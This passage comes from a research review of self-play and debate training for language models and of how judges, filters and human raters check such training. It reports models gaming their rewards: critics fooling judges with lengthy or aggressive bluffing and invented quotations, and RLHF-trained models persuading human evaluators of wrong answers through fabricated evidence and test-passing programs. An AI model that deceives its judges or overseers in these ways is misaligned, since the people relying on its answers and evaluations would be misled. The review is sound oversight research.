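| Filter | Problem-setter's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | none | none | about 14% | about 53% |
| On | real output | real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | real output | agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | claimed output | agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | real output | real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | claimed output | real output | 0.6% | 58% |
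| Off | real output | agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | claimed output | agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did almost as well in Python as one rewarded for correct answers. Without the filter, every Python run collapsed. Under the agreement reward, the solver reached almost total agreement and almost zero accuracy within about 200 steps. Bad problems earned more reward than good ones because the solver agreed with itself most easily on problems with no clear answer.

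Training runs rewarded with the real output failed for another reason. Without the filter, the problem-setter wrote programs whose output changed between executions, for example because Python stored a set of items in a different order. This made the "correct" output partly arbitrary. That can't happen in the artificial language, where the same rewards kept the model near its starting level.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, and that no reward is enough without it. The second claim is too strong for the artificial language, where a reward based on real outputs prevented collapse without the filter, though it did not produce clear improvement. The gains with the filter on are also uncertain there, since each score comes from only 150 problems. The filter is also a substantial outside check, because a Python interpreter decided which problems the solver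 saw, even when it did not affect the reward. R-Zero has no comparable check, and its filter instead removes problems on which the solver's answers agree too much or too little. Turning R-Zero's filter off lowered the maths score from 49.1 to 47.4 and a general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7.

In one case, without the filter and with a solver rewarded for agreement, the model collapsed faster when the problem-setter had access to the real outputs than when it relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues think clean, well-formed problems made it easier for the solver to settle on a stock answer.

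They also let a fixed share of the failed programs through the filter. With 5% getting through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy during training rose from 16 to 44 points, but accuracy on new Python problems hardly changed, at 66.8% compared with 67.4%. With 40% getting through, that accuracy fell to 0.4%. An average that included other kinds of programming task did not show this collapse, because it was still 32.9%, slightly above its starting level.

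These thresholds may not be stable. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let 5% of failed programs through. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under the strict filter. This loss was far larger than when 5% got through from the start.

A strict filter also limits the supply of new problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed problems entered the training pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the older ones. Loosening the filter didn't help, because it added bad problems without adding useful ones. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing in new problems from outside the loop.

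## Debate training checked against correct answers and other judges

In debate training, two models, or one model in two roles, argue in front of a judge, and each earns reward by persuading it. The method depends on the judge being able to recognise a mistake when a debater points it out, even if the judge can't solve the problem itself.

Debate training can improve how often a debater wins, how often the judge reaches the right verdict, and how often the trained model's own answers are right. An improvement in one doesn't guarantee an improvement in the others. If both debaters become more persuasive, the judge's accuracy rises only if the extra skill helps the side with the right answer more. The judge can also become less accurate while the model's answers improve, because training can improve them as long as right answers receive more reward than wrong ones on average.

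In the most detailed experiment, maths accuracy fell when the model trained with the judge alone, and debate training prevented this. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because a critic that could write more learned to fool the judge. Other experiments gave conflicting results on whether the critic needs training.

### Stronger debaters and a more accurate judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to debate questions about short stories. Each question had two candidate answers, and the researchers assigned one to each debater. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted from it.

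The model first copied debates by people and GPT-4, then trained on its own debates with a variant of DPO. Ordinary DPO records only which of two answers is better. Here, the strength of the preference depended on the judge's confidence. If two speeches for the same side left the judge with confidence r₁ and r₂ in that side, the target probability of preferring the first speech was

σ(7(r₁ − r₂))

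With confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, the target is 0.80, so training treats the first speech as probably better rather than certainly better.

In a tournament between saved versions of the model, the version trained only to copy debates won 31% of the time, and the fully trained version won 67%. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions kept out of training. The reward did not use correct answers, so the judge's accuracy was a held-out measure.

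As a control, Arnesen and colleagues trained a single advocate that argued for an assigned answer without an opponent. It also became more persuasive, convincing the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve. Averaged over all the saved versions, the judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one advocate and 77% after a debate.

Most of that gap seems to come from reading arguments for both sides. When the judge read speeches from two advocates who had never seen each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time. Debates with one speech per side worked as well as debates with two, so the debaters' replies to each other added little.

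An untrained GPT-4o served as a second judge. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the single advocates. The two judges therefore ranked the debaters similarly, but this could also happen if the same tricks misled both. There is some evidence that the arguments improved, since training nearly doubled the number of words the debaters quoted from the story, while the single advocates quoted less and repeated themselves more.

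The experiment can't show whether debate makes a model answer more accurately, because the debaters never chose their own answers.

### Training a solver and a critic

In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, one Gemini model acts as both a solver, which chooses its own answer to a problem, and a critic of that answer. A frozen, weaker judge splits its votes between the two roles. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

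To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely its verdicts match the answer key. Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects. The coefficient is

(TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge has a coefficient of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has a coefficient of about 0. If 70 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts 63 of those, along with 9 of the 30 wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.61. If the solver learns to fool the judge, and the judge then accepts 68 right solutions and 24 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.29, although 74% of the verdicts are still correct.

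The coefficient also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions. The judge–truth gap can fail to show these errors because wrongly rejected solutions offset wrongly accepted ones.

The table gives peak accuracy on problems kept out of training.

| Source of the solver's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing the critic | 4 | 74.7% |
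| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key.

The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's coefficient fell. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off instead of declining, which makes training with the critic much safer.

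The solver's tricks also carried over to new problems. The gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was much smaller when a judge gave the reward than when an answer key did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

The 2-point lead at the peak is less certain than it looks. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They also used the same test problems to locate each run's peak and to measure it. This would favour debate, because a run that stays near its best level for a long time has more chances of a lucky peak than one that soon declines.

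Debate training also changes the solver more slowly. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the apparent resistance to reward hacking could therefore be because slower training delayed the hacking rather than prevented it. But the solver reached a higher peak than the baseline, and its accuracy had levelled off about 40% of the way through training, so delay doesn't explain the whole difference. An equally slow single-player run would still be a fairer comparison.

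### Cross-play between solvers and critics

Kenton and colleagues tested when each role stopped improving by matching each saved solver with the critic saved at the same time and with those saved 5% of the training run earlier and later. Later solvers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, while later critics did better against a fixed solver until about 25%. After that, neither role made consistent progress, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

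These matches pair solvers only with critics from nearby versions, so they can't show whether a late solver would lose to a much earlier critic, as version 4 lost to version 2 in the rock, paper, scissors example. The judge also decides every match, so a solver's rising win rate could come from better maths or better persuasion. Accuracy against the answer key rose over the same period and levelled off at about the same point, which is some evidence for better maths.

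### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic's comments grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. The judge was biased towards longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that accuracy then collapsed.

If the critic always wins, the solver can't learn from the reward, because right and wrong solutions both earn 0. The critic also has a built-in advantage, because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any objection.

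The researchers restored the balance by setting limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further the text ran over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated the game.

A 150-word limit is too short to explain some errors. Kenton and colleagues think that players will learn to exploit the judge during debate training unless developers restrict them.

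The limit also complicates the claim that debate works without an answer key. The key didn't affect the reward, but the researchers used it to see that accuracy had collapsed in the early runs. On a task without a key, the critic's near-perfect win rate would have been a warning, but the researchers couldn't have used it to tell which limit fixed the problem.

Other changes to the game didn't help. Allowing draws gave results similar to or worse than the single-player baseline. In runs without a critic, having the judge compare two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making the solver write numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

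### Another round for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge very quickly. Adding the critic slowed the decline in the judge's coefficient, and giving the solver a rebuttal slowed it further.

With the rebuttal, the solver nearly matched the accuracy it had reached under the normal judge with one critique. A rebuttal did not help under the normal judge, apparently because one critique had already kept the judge's performance stable. Extra rounds may therefore be most useful when the judge relies on the debaters for checking.

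This fits the purpose of debate, which is to help a judge that knows less than the debaters. But the arguments were often poor. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, even when the solver had no chance to reply. When the solver could reply, it used bold text, capitals and accusations of its own.

### Reliable verdicts from unreliable critics

The critic was often unreliable even when the judge's verdicts stayed accurate. With one prompt, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. With a second prompt, it was supposed to make the strongest case against the solution, and training produced the same behaviour with both. The critic pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as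 whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

A critic that unfairly attacks right solutions can still help the solver learn if it reduces the votes for wrong solutions more. Suppose that, without a critic, right solutions would get 90% of the votes and wrong ones 80%. If the critic's attacks lower these shares to 70% and 20%, the difference in reward grows from 10 points to 50.

Kenton and colleagues accept this trade-off. They would keep only the solver's first answer in deployment, and they compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated lawyer who argues a case regardless of the facts. They acknowledge that the actual critic fell short of this ideal, with demands in capital letters that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw.

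The solver and the critic share weights, so the model that people would use has also learned to bluff. Paulus and colleagues had a similar worry about using one model for attack and defence. The accuracy results cover only maths, so they don't show whether the bluffing spreads to other tasks.

The reward also overrode instructions to be dishonest. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it obeyed at first, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. This is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

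Training a critic to be honest was difficult. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic on solutions from a frozen solver. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it was rewarded for its own verdict, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

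### When an untrained critic helps

A critic can also be useful without any training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution, whereas the critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment gained by attacking. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer without a critic.

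The researchers measured judge accuracy with macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The table also shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

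| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1, no critic | Macro-F1, debate | Checked, no critic | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

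Debate helped the first three pairs, mainly because the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it could summarise what the critic said.

The gain depends partly on the judge's prompt. For the larger Qwen pair, a simpler prompt cut it from 14.0 points to 7.3. The judge got the full benefit from one critique, and later speeches made almost no difference.

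The checking figures cover only the judge's correct verdicts, so a high rate doesn't mean that the judge is independent. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an extended account by the same researchers, reports that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. The critic tends to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the difference, but the researchers suspect that the judge mostly follows the critic.

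The extended account adds maths problems, where the baseline determines whether debate appears to help. With gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.750 when it saw the solution alone, 0.682 after reading the solver's defence, and 0.746 after a debate. Debate avoided the harm done by the defence but did not improve on the solution alone. Only the larger Qwen pair did better with a full debate than with the solution alone (0.690 against 0.641); the smaller pair did worse (0.575 against 0.625).

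The solution-only condition most closely matches Kenton and colleagues' baseline. An untrained critic doesn't reliably improve a judge's verdicts on maths, so it makes sense that the main benefit in their experiment was slower decline during training.

Results also vary between judges on other tasks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates about science and technology raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's, which went from 85.3% to 78.9%.

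### Does the critic have to learn?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested the critic's role more cheaply in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). Instead of changing a model's weights, the researchers generated many answers and favoured the ones that a judge scored highly. If the judge's scores rank N solutions from worst to best, the chance of selecting the one in position k after n random draws is

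(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

Drawing 10 times from 50 solutions gives the top-ranked solution an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. The researchers applied the same method to critiques, favouring those that lowered the judge's score most. They could then optimise the solver, the critic or both, which cost about $500 per question, including rebuttals.

The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning switched off, and the main judge was an open model that answered "yes" or "no". The 28 questions covered programming, the original ARC-AGI puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean programming language. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented the drop, but selecting the most damaging critiques barely changed average accuracy further.

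A rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. To test whether debate helped only by adding text, the researchers gave the solver an equal allowance for extra thinking. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on proofs.

One programming problem shows how the choice of critique can change a judge's estimate. The task was to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. A wrong solution used the formula N · M · (N · M + N − 1), which gives 6 for two arms of length 1. One critic also calculated 6 and treated this as a match, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A more effective critic calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to 0%.

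The second critic was right to reject the formula, but its own figure was also wrong, and the judge reached the right verdict from a faulty calculation. The correct value is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average.

In a follow-up, one of the researchers found that extra critiques helped mostly because the judge's scores were averaged over several critiques. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The judge may therefore benefit more from several opinions than from a more adversarial critic.

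Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver, because frozen critics did no better than no critic in their preliminary runs. They give no figures for these runs.

### Why the experiments disagree

A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, trained both the solver and the critic, and reward hacking worsened. The solver became more accurate on maths problems, but the critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not the solutions were correct, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

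The solver could still improve because its reward remained informative. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, most right solutions lose, but a right solution is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one.

The table compares the three experiments that put a solver or critic under pressure to win.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
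|---|---|---|---|
| Task | hard competition maths | easier maths, mostly solved at the start | code, puzzles and proofs |
| Optimisation | long training | shorter training | selection among samples |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, one-word verdict |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens | one to three paragraphs |

The length limit is probably one reason the two training experiments conflict. A critique of 768 tokens can be several times longer than 150 words, and Kenton and colleagues' own critics dominated the game when they could write at length. The weaker judge probably made this easier. Wells and colleagues saw the same problem develop more gradually with a stronger judge, so a stronger judge alone doesn't remove it.

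The task may also matter. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the gain in accuracy could then have come from the model learning to reason within that limit. A critic also has few real errors to find when most solutions are right, so it has more to gain from inventing them.

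The disagreement over frozen critics may be due to differences in how strongly the solver is optimised. Selecting among 50 solutions can only find behaviour that the original model already produces fairly often. Over a long training run, a solver can learn a trick that the original model would almost never use, and a frozen critic can't learn to expose it. Similarly, training against fixed opponents in SPIRAL's language games helped at first and then levelled off. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that training the critic may start to matter only once the solver has learned to beat an untrained one.

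Debate training may also fail with very small models because they settle into uninformative strategies instead of learning to argue well. Guan and Hou (2026) observed this in *When Debate Fails* when they trained 1-billion-parameter models on a more complicated form of debate.

Separating these explanations would require changing one feature at a time. The most useful run would repeat Kenton and colleagues' training with a frozen copy of the original model as the critic, keeping the word limit and learning rate the same. If accuracy rose and then fell, the critic would need to be trained. If accuracy held, most of the benefit would come from giving the judge a second opinion, and developers could avoid training a model to bluff.

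## Human judges as the outside check

People can tell that a gain is only relative when an ordinary reader can easily see the flaw, as with the model that refused to write and then praised its own refusal. They do much worse when finding the flaw takes longer than reading the answer. In one experiment, training made a model's wrong answers so convincing that people with three minutes per question made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

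### Essays graded by their own author

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model grade and revise 23 personal essays from college applications. As judge, the model scored an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested changes. It then revised the essay in the role of author. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original. The model's weights never changed, so any reward hacking had to come from the conversation.

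The researchers also hired 23 annotators with a humanities background to score the essays by the same criteria. Three annotators scored each essay, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series. The researchers had a fresh copy of the model score the essays too, giving it only the essay and not the conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the annotators', which fell in the last round. Grammar scores from both kept rising, but the annotators' scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or declined.

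The fresh copy's scores stayed close to the annotators', so self-grading alone didn't explain the problem. Pan and colleagues let each role see either one or three earlier rounds. When both roles saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the annotators', more so with three rounds than with one. When the roles saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though 23 essays per condition could easily be too few to detect a small gap. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way.

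GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the annotators' scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. That fits the idea that stronger models are less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to establish it.

A fresh copy is an easy way to check for this kind of drift, but it is a poor substitute for human judges once a model has trained against its judge. In the maths experiments, even a frozen copy of the original judge accepted far more wrong answers after training.

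Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) found a similar divergence in *SOTOPIA-π*, where they did change the weights. Their agents role-played social situations, such as persuading a friend to join a trip. They first trained Mistral-7B to imitate GPT-4's conversations, then trained it on its own conversations that GPT-4 rated highly. The table shows how well two agents achieved their goals in 14 hard scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 10.

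| Agent | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after training | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 rated the small model almost as highly as itself, but human judges rated the small model nearly a full point below GPT-4. They still rated it above the untrained model, so only part of the gain depended on having GPT-4 as the judge.

### People as partners and opponents

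In a game, people can play against the model instead of grading it, so nobody has to spot its mistakes. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used a negotiation game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each item has a different private value for each player. The players talk, then submit proposals, and both score zero if the proposals don't match. If the players' items are worth X and Y points, the first player's reward is

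X + λY

With λ = 1 the game is cooperative, with λ = 0 each player cares only about their own points, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum.

In each round, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself, then trained on the dialogues with above-average rewards. Liao and colleagues also paid 60 crowdworkers per point to play against saved versions of the model, and collected 1,175 games. The table shows the best average rewards after training and the agreement rates after ten rounds.

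| Measure | With itself, before | With itself, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, own points only | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Reward, cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Agreement, own points only | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Agreement, cooperative | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Most of the gain carried over to games with people, but it came from reaching agreement more often. In games where players cared only about their own points and reached a deal, further training still correlated with higher scores in self-play (0.34) but not with people (−0.04). Any improvement in bargaining was therefore only relative to the model's self-play partner. The model had mainly learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, much as SPIRAL's models learned to avoid illegal moves.

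Self-play worked worst in the zero-sum version of the game, where game theory gives the most reason to expect it to work. So few games had a positive score that Liao and colleagues also kept agreements worth zero as training examples. The model learned to reach agreements with itself, but in early tests it routinely failed to reach them with people. It also showed no improvement against GPT-4 in 100 games per round.

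More recently, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained agents on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, where some players hide their allegiance. People rated the trained agents' behaviour as more strategic, persuasive and socially useful. Most of the training used fixed opponents, so these ratings are only indirect evidence about self-play. Persuasiveness is also an awkward measure in a game that rewards lying. Tests with a known answer are easier to interpret. In one, a 7B model's accuracy at identifying hidden teams in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%.

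### When wrong answers become more convincing

Human judges are a weaker check if the training reward was designed to predict their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human judgments. Their experiment did not use self-play or self-grading.

On one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. One reward model learned from people's verdicts on such arguments, and another from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. On the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests.

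In the main study, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge the answer to each question, with the story in front of them. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
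|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate after training. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison.

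The trained model fabricated more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. One program passed four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained model's answers as on the original model's, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

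When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. The model therefore seems to have learned to mislead people from being trained on the imperfect reward.

A model trained on its own judgments isn't directly rewarded for fooling people. But it learned to judge largely from human writing and ratings, so it may share some weaknesses with human judges. People should readily notice a trick that exploits a quirk in the model's judging, such as a fake end-of-response marker, but they are less likely to notice an invented statistic, which can impress them as well as the model.

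### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the model was given fewer than 500 tokens of each during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories at all. Because neither the model nor the reward models could reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the model could learn little except persuasion. In a rerun, it chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

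Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general reward and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but perhaps not all of the original reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

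In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues reply that many companies still have to shorten text during training, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates supervisors who have no time to read it.

The human results still show that people can be misled by a model that has learned to persuade without learning to be right. They are much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a model. The programming result is probably sounder, because shortening affected only about a third of the problems. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the shortening explained most of that effect.

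### Training solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make solutions easier to check. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school maths problems in two roles. Its task was to convince a much smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions as the helpful prover and wrong ones as the sneaky prover.

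Each round began by training a verifier, with the help of an answer key, to score right solutions above wrong ones. The prover then trained against that verifier. If s is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch, the prover's reward was

- s, if s is positive and the solution suits the role
- −s, if s is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1, if s is zero or negative.

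A helpful prover therefore loses most when its solution is convincing but wrong. In the idealised game, the verifier moves first and the prover responds as well as it can. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, at equilibrium, the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, and the verifier accepts them and would reject any wrong solution.

In the main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution without a calculator or scratch paper. They made 15,983 judgments on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. When the model had trained only to get the right answer, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. After the helpful prover had trained with the verifier, the contractors judged its solutions about as accurately as the original model's. The helpful prover solved more problems than the original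 model but fewer than the model trained only for correctness.

The contractors were a held-out check because the reward came from a small model and an answer key. Solutions that the small verifier could check were also easier for people to check. The sneaky prover's tricks may also have worked on people. In a pilot, ten contractors judged its wrong solutions less accurately in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice would have raised their accuracy over that time and fatigue would have lowered it, so it's hard to tell which way the result is biased.

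A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and the resulting solutions were hard to follow. One suggested reason is that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though Kirchner and colleagues say that poorly tuned settings could also be responsible. If the first explanation is right, it would be a problem for self-rewarding training, where the author and judge are the same size by design.

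### People judging debates

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate on the same collection of story questions that Wen and colleagues used. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for opposite answers. The judges couldn't read the story, but a program marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive, rather than training the debaters.

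| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and people often believed it. When the judges were models, their verdicts became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did.

Wen and colleagues' readers had access to the story, but even before the model's training they were right only 57–59% of the time, about as often as Khan and colleagues' judges were without help. The two studies used different questions and models, but a likely reason for the low accuracy is that the readers had three minutes for a story that takes about 15 minutes to read.

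The 88% figure depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct. Choosing the best of 16 arguments also optimizes far less for persuading the judge than Kenton and colleagues' long training did, so people might judge less accurately when the debaters are trained.

### Designing a human evaluation

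Blinding keeps raters from favouring the model they expect to be better. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) describes a careful version, in which raters saw anonymous pairs in random order, without the automatic scores or the other raters' verdicts. Blinding is less effective when training has changed the answers in an obvious way, for example by doubling their length.

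Raters also need enough expertise to recognise the errors. Most studies screen them, so the results describe people more careful than typical users. Wen and colleagues dropped 10 of their 45 readers after a trial, including some who had blindly agreed with the model. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of 30 judges, chosen for their explanations and their agreement with one another. They did not use the answer key to select judges, because the correct answers would then have influenced who was on the panel.

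The right time limit depends on what the researchers want to know. Forty-five seconds is enough to test whether a solution is easy to check, but too short to test whether a hard one is right. Giving some raters unlimited time would help separate ease of checking from correctness, since if only hurried raters miss an error, they lack attention rather than ability.

Tools help raters most when they check something the model hasn't learned to satisfy. The students' simple tests were too similar to the ones used in the reward, and tests with unusual or very large inputs would have been more independent. Chatbots are worth excluding, because a rater who consults one brings a model's judgment back into the human check. Wen and colleagues disabled copying from the page for this reason.

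Agreement between raters shows whether they are applying the same standard. Raw agreement can be misleading, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa,

(A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the share of answers on which two raters agree and C is the share expected by chance. If both raters accept 80% of answers, they will agree on 68% by chance, so actual agreement of 80% gives a kappa of only 0.38. Measuring agreement requires several people to rate the same answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) used nine people per response and ran two model judges three times each, because a judge can agree with itself without agreeing with people. Agreement among people doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the same persuasive mistake can fool them all.

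The number of prompts limits how small a difference a study can detect. For a win rate p measured on n independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n]

Near a 50% win rate, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points for 50 prompts (the number in Yuan and colleagues' human comparison), 8 points for 150 and 3 points for 1,000. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a blind comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning, with three non-expert raters and 150 pairs. The paper describes this as a supplementary check, not a statistically powered study. Adding raters reduces the noise in each verdict, but three opinions on each of 150 prompts are not equivalent to one opinion on each of 450.

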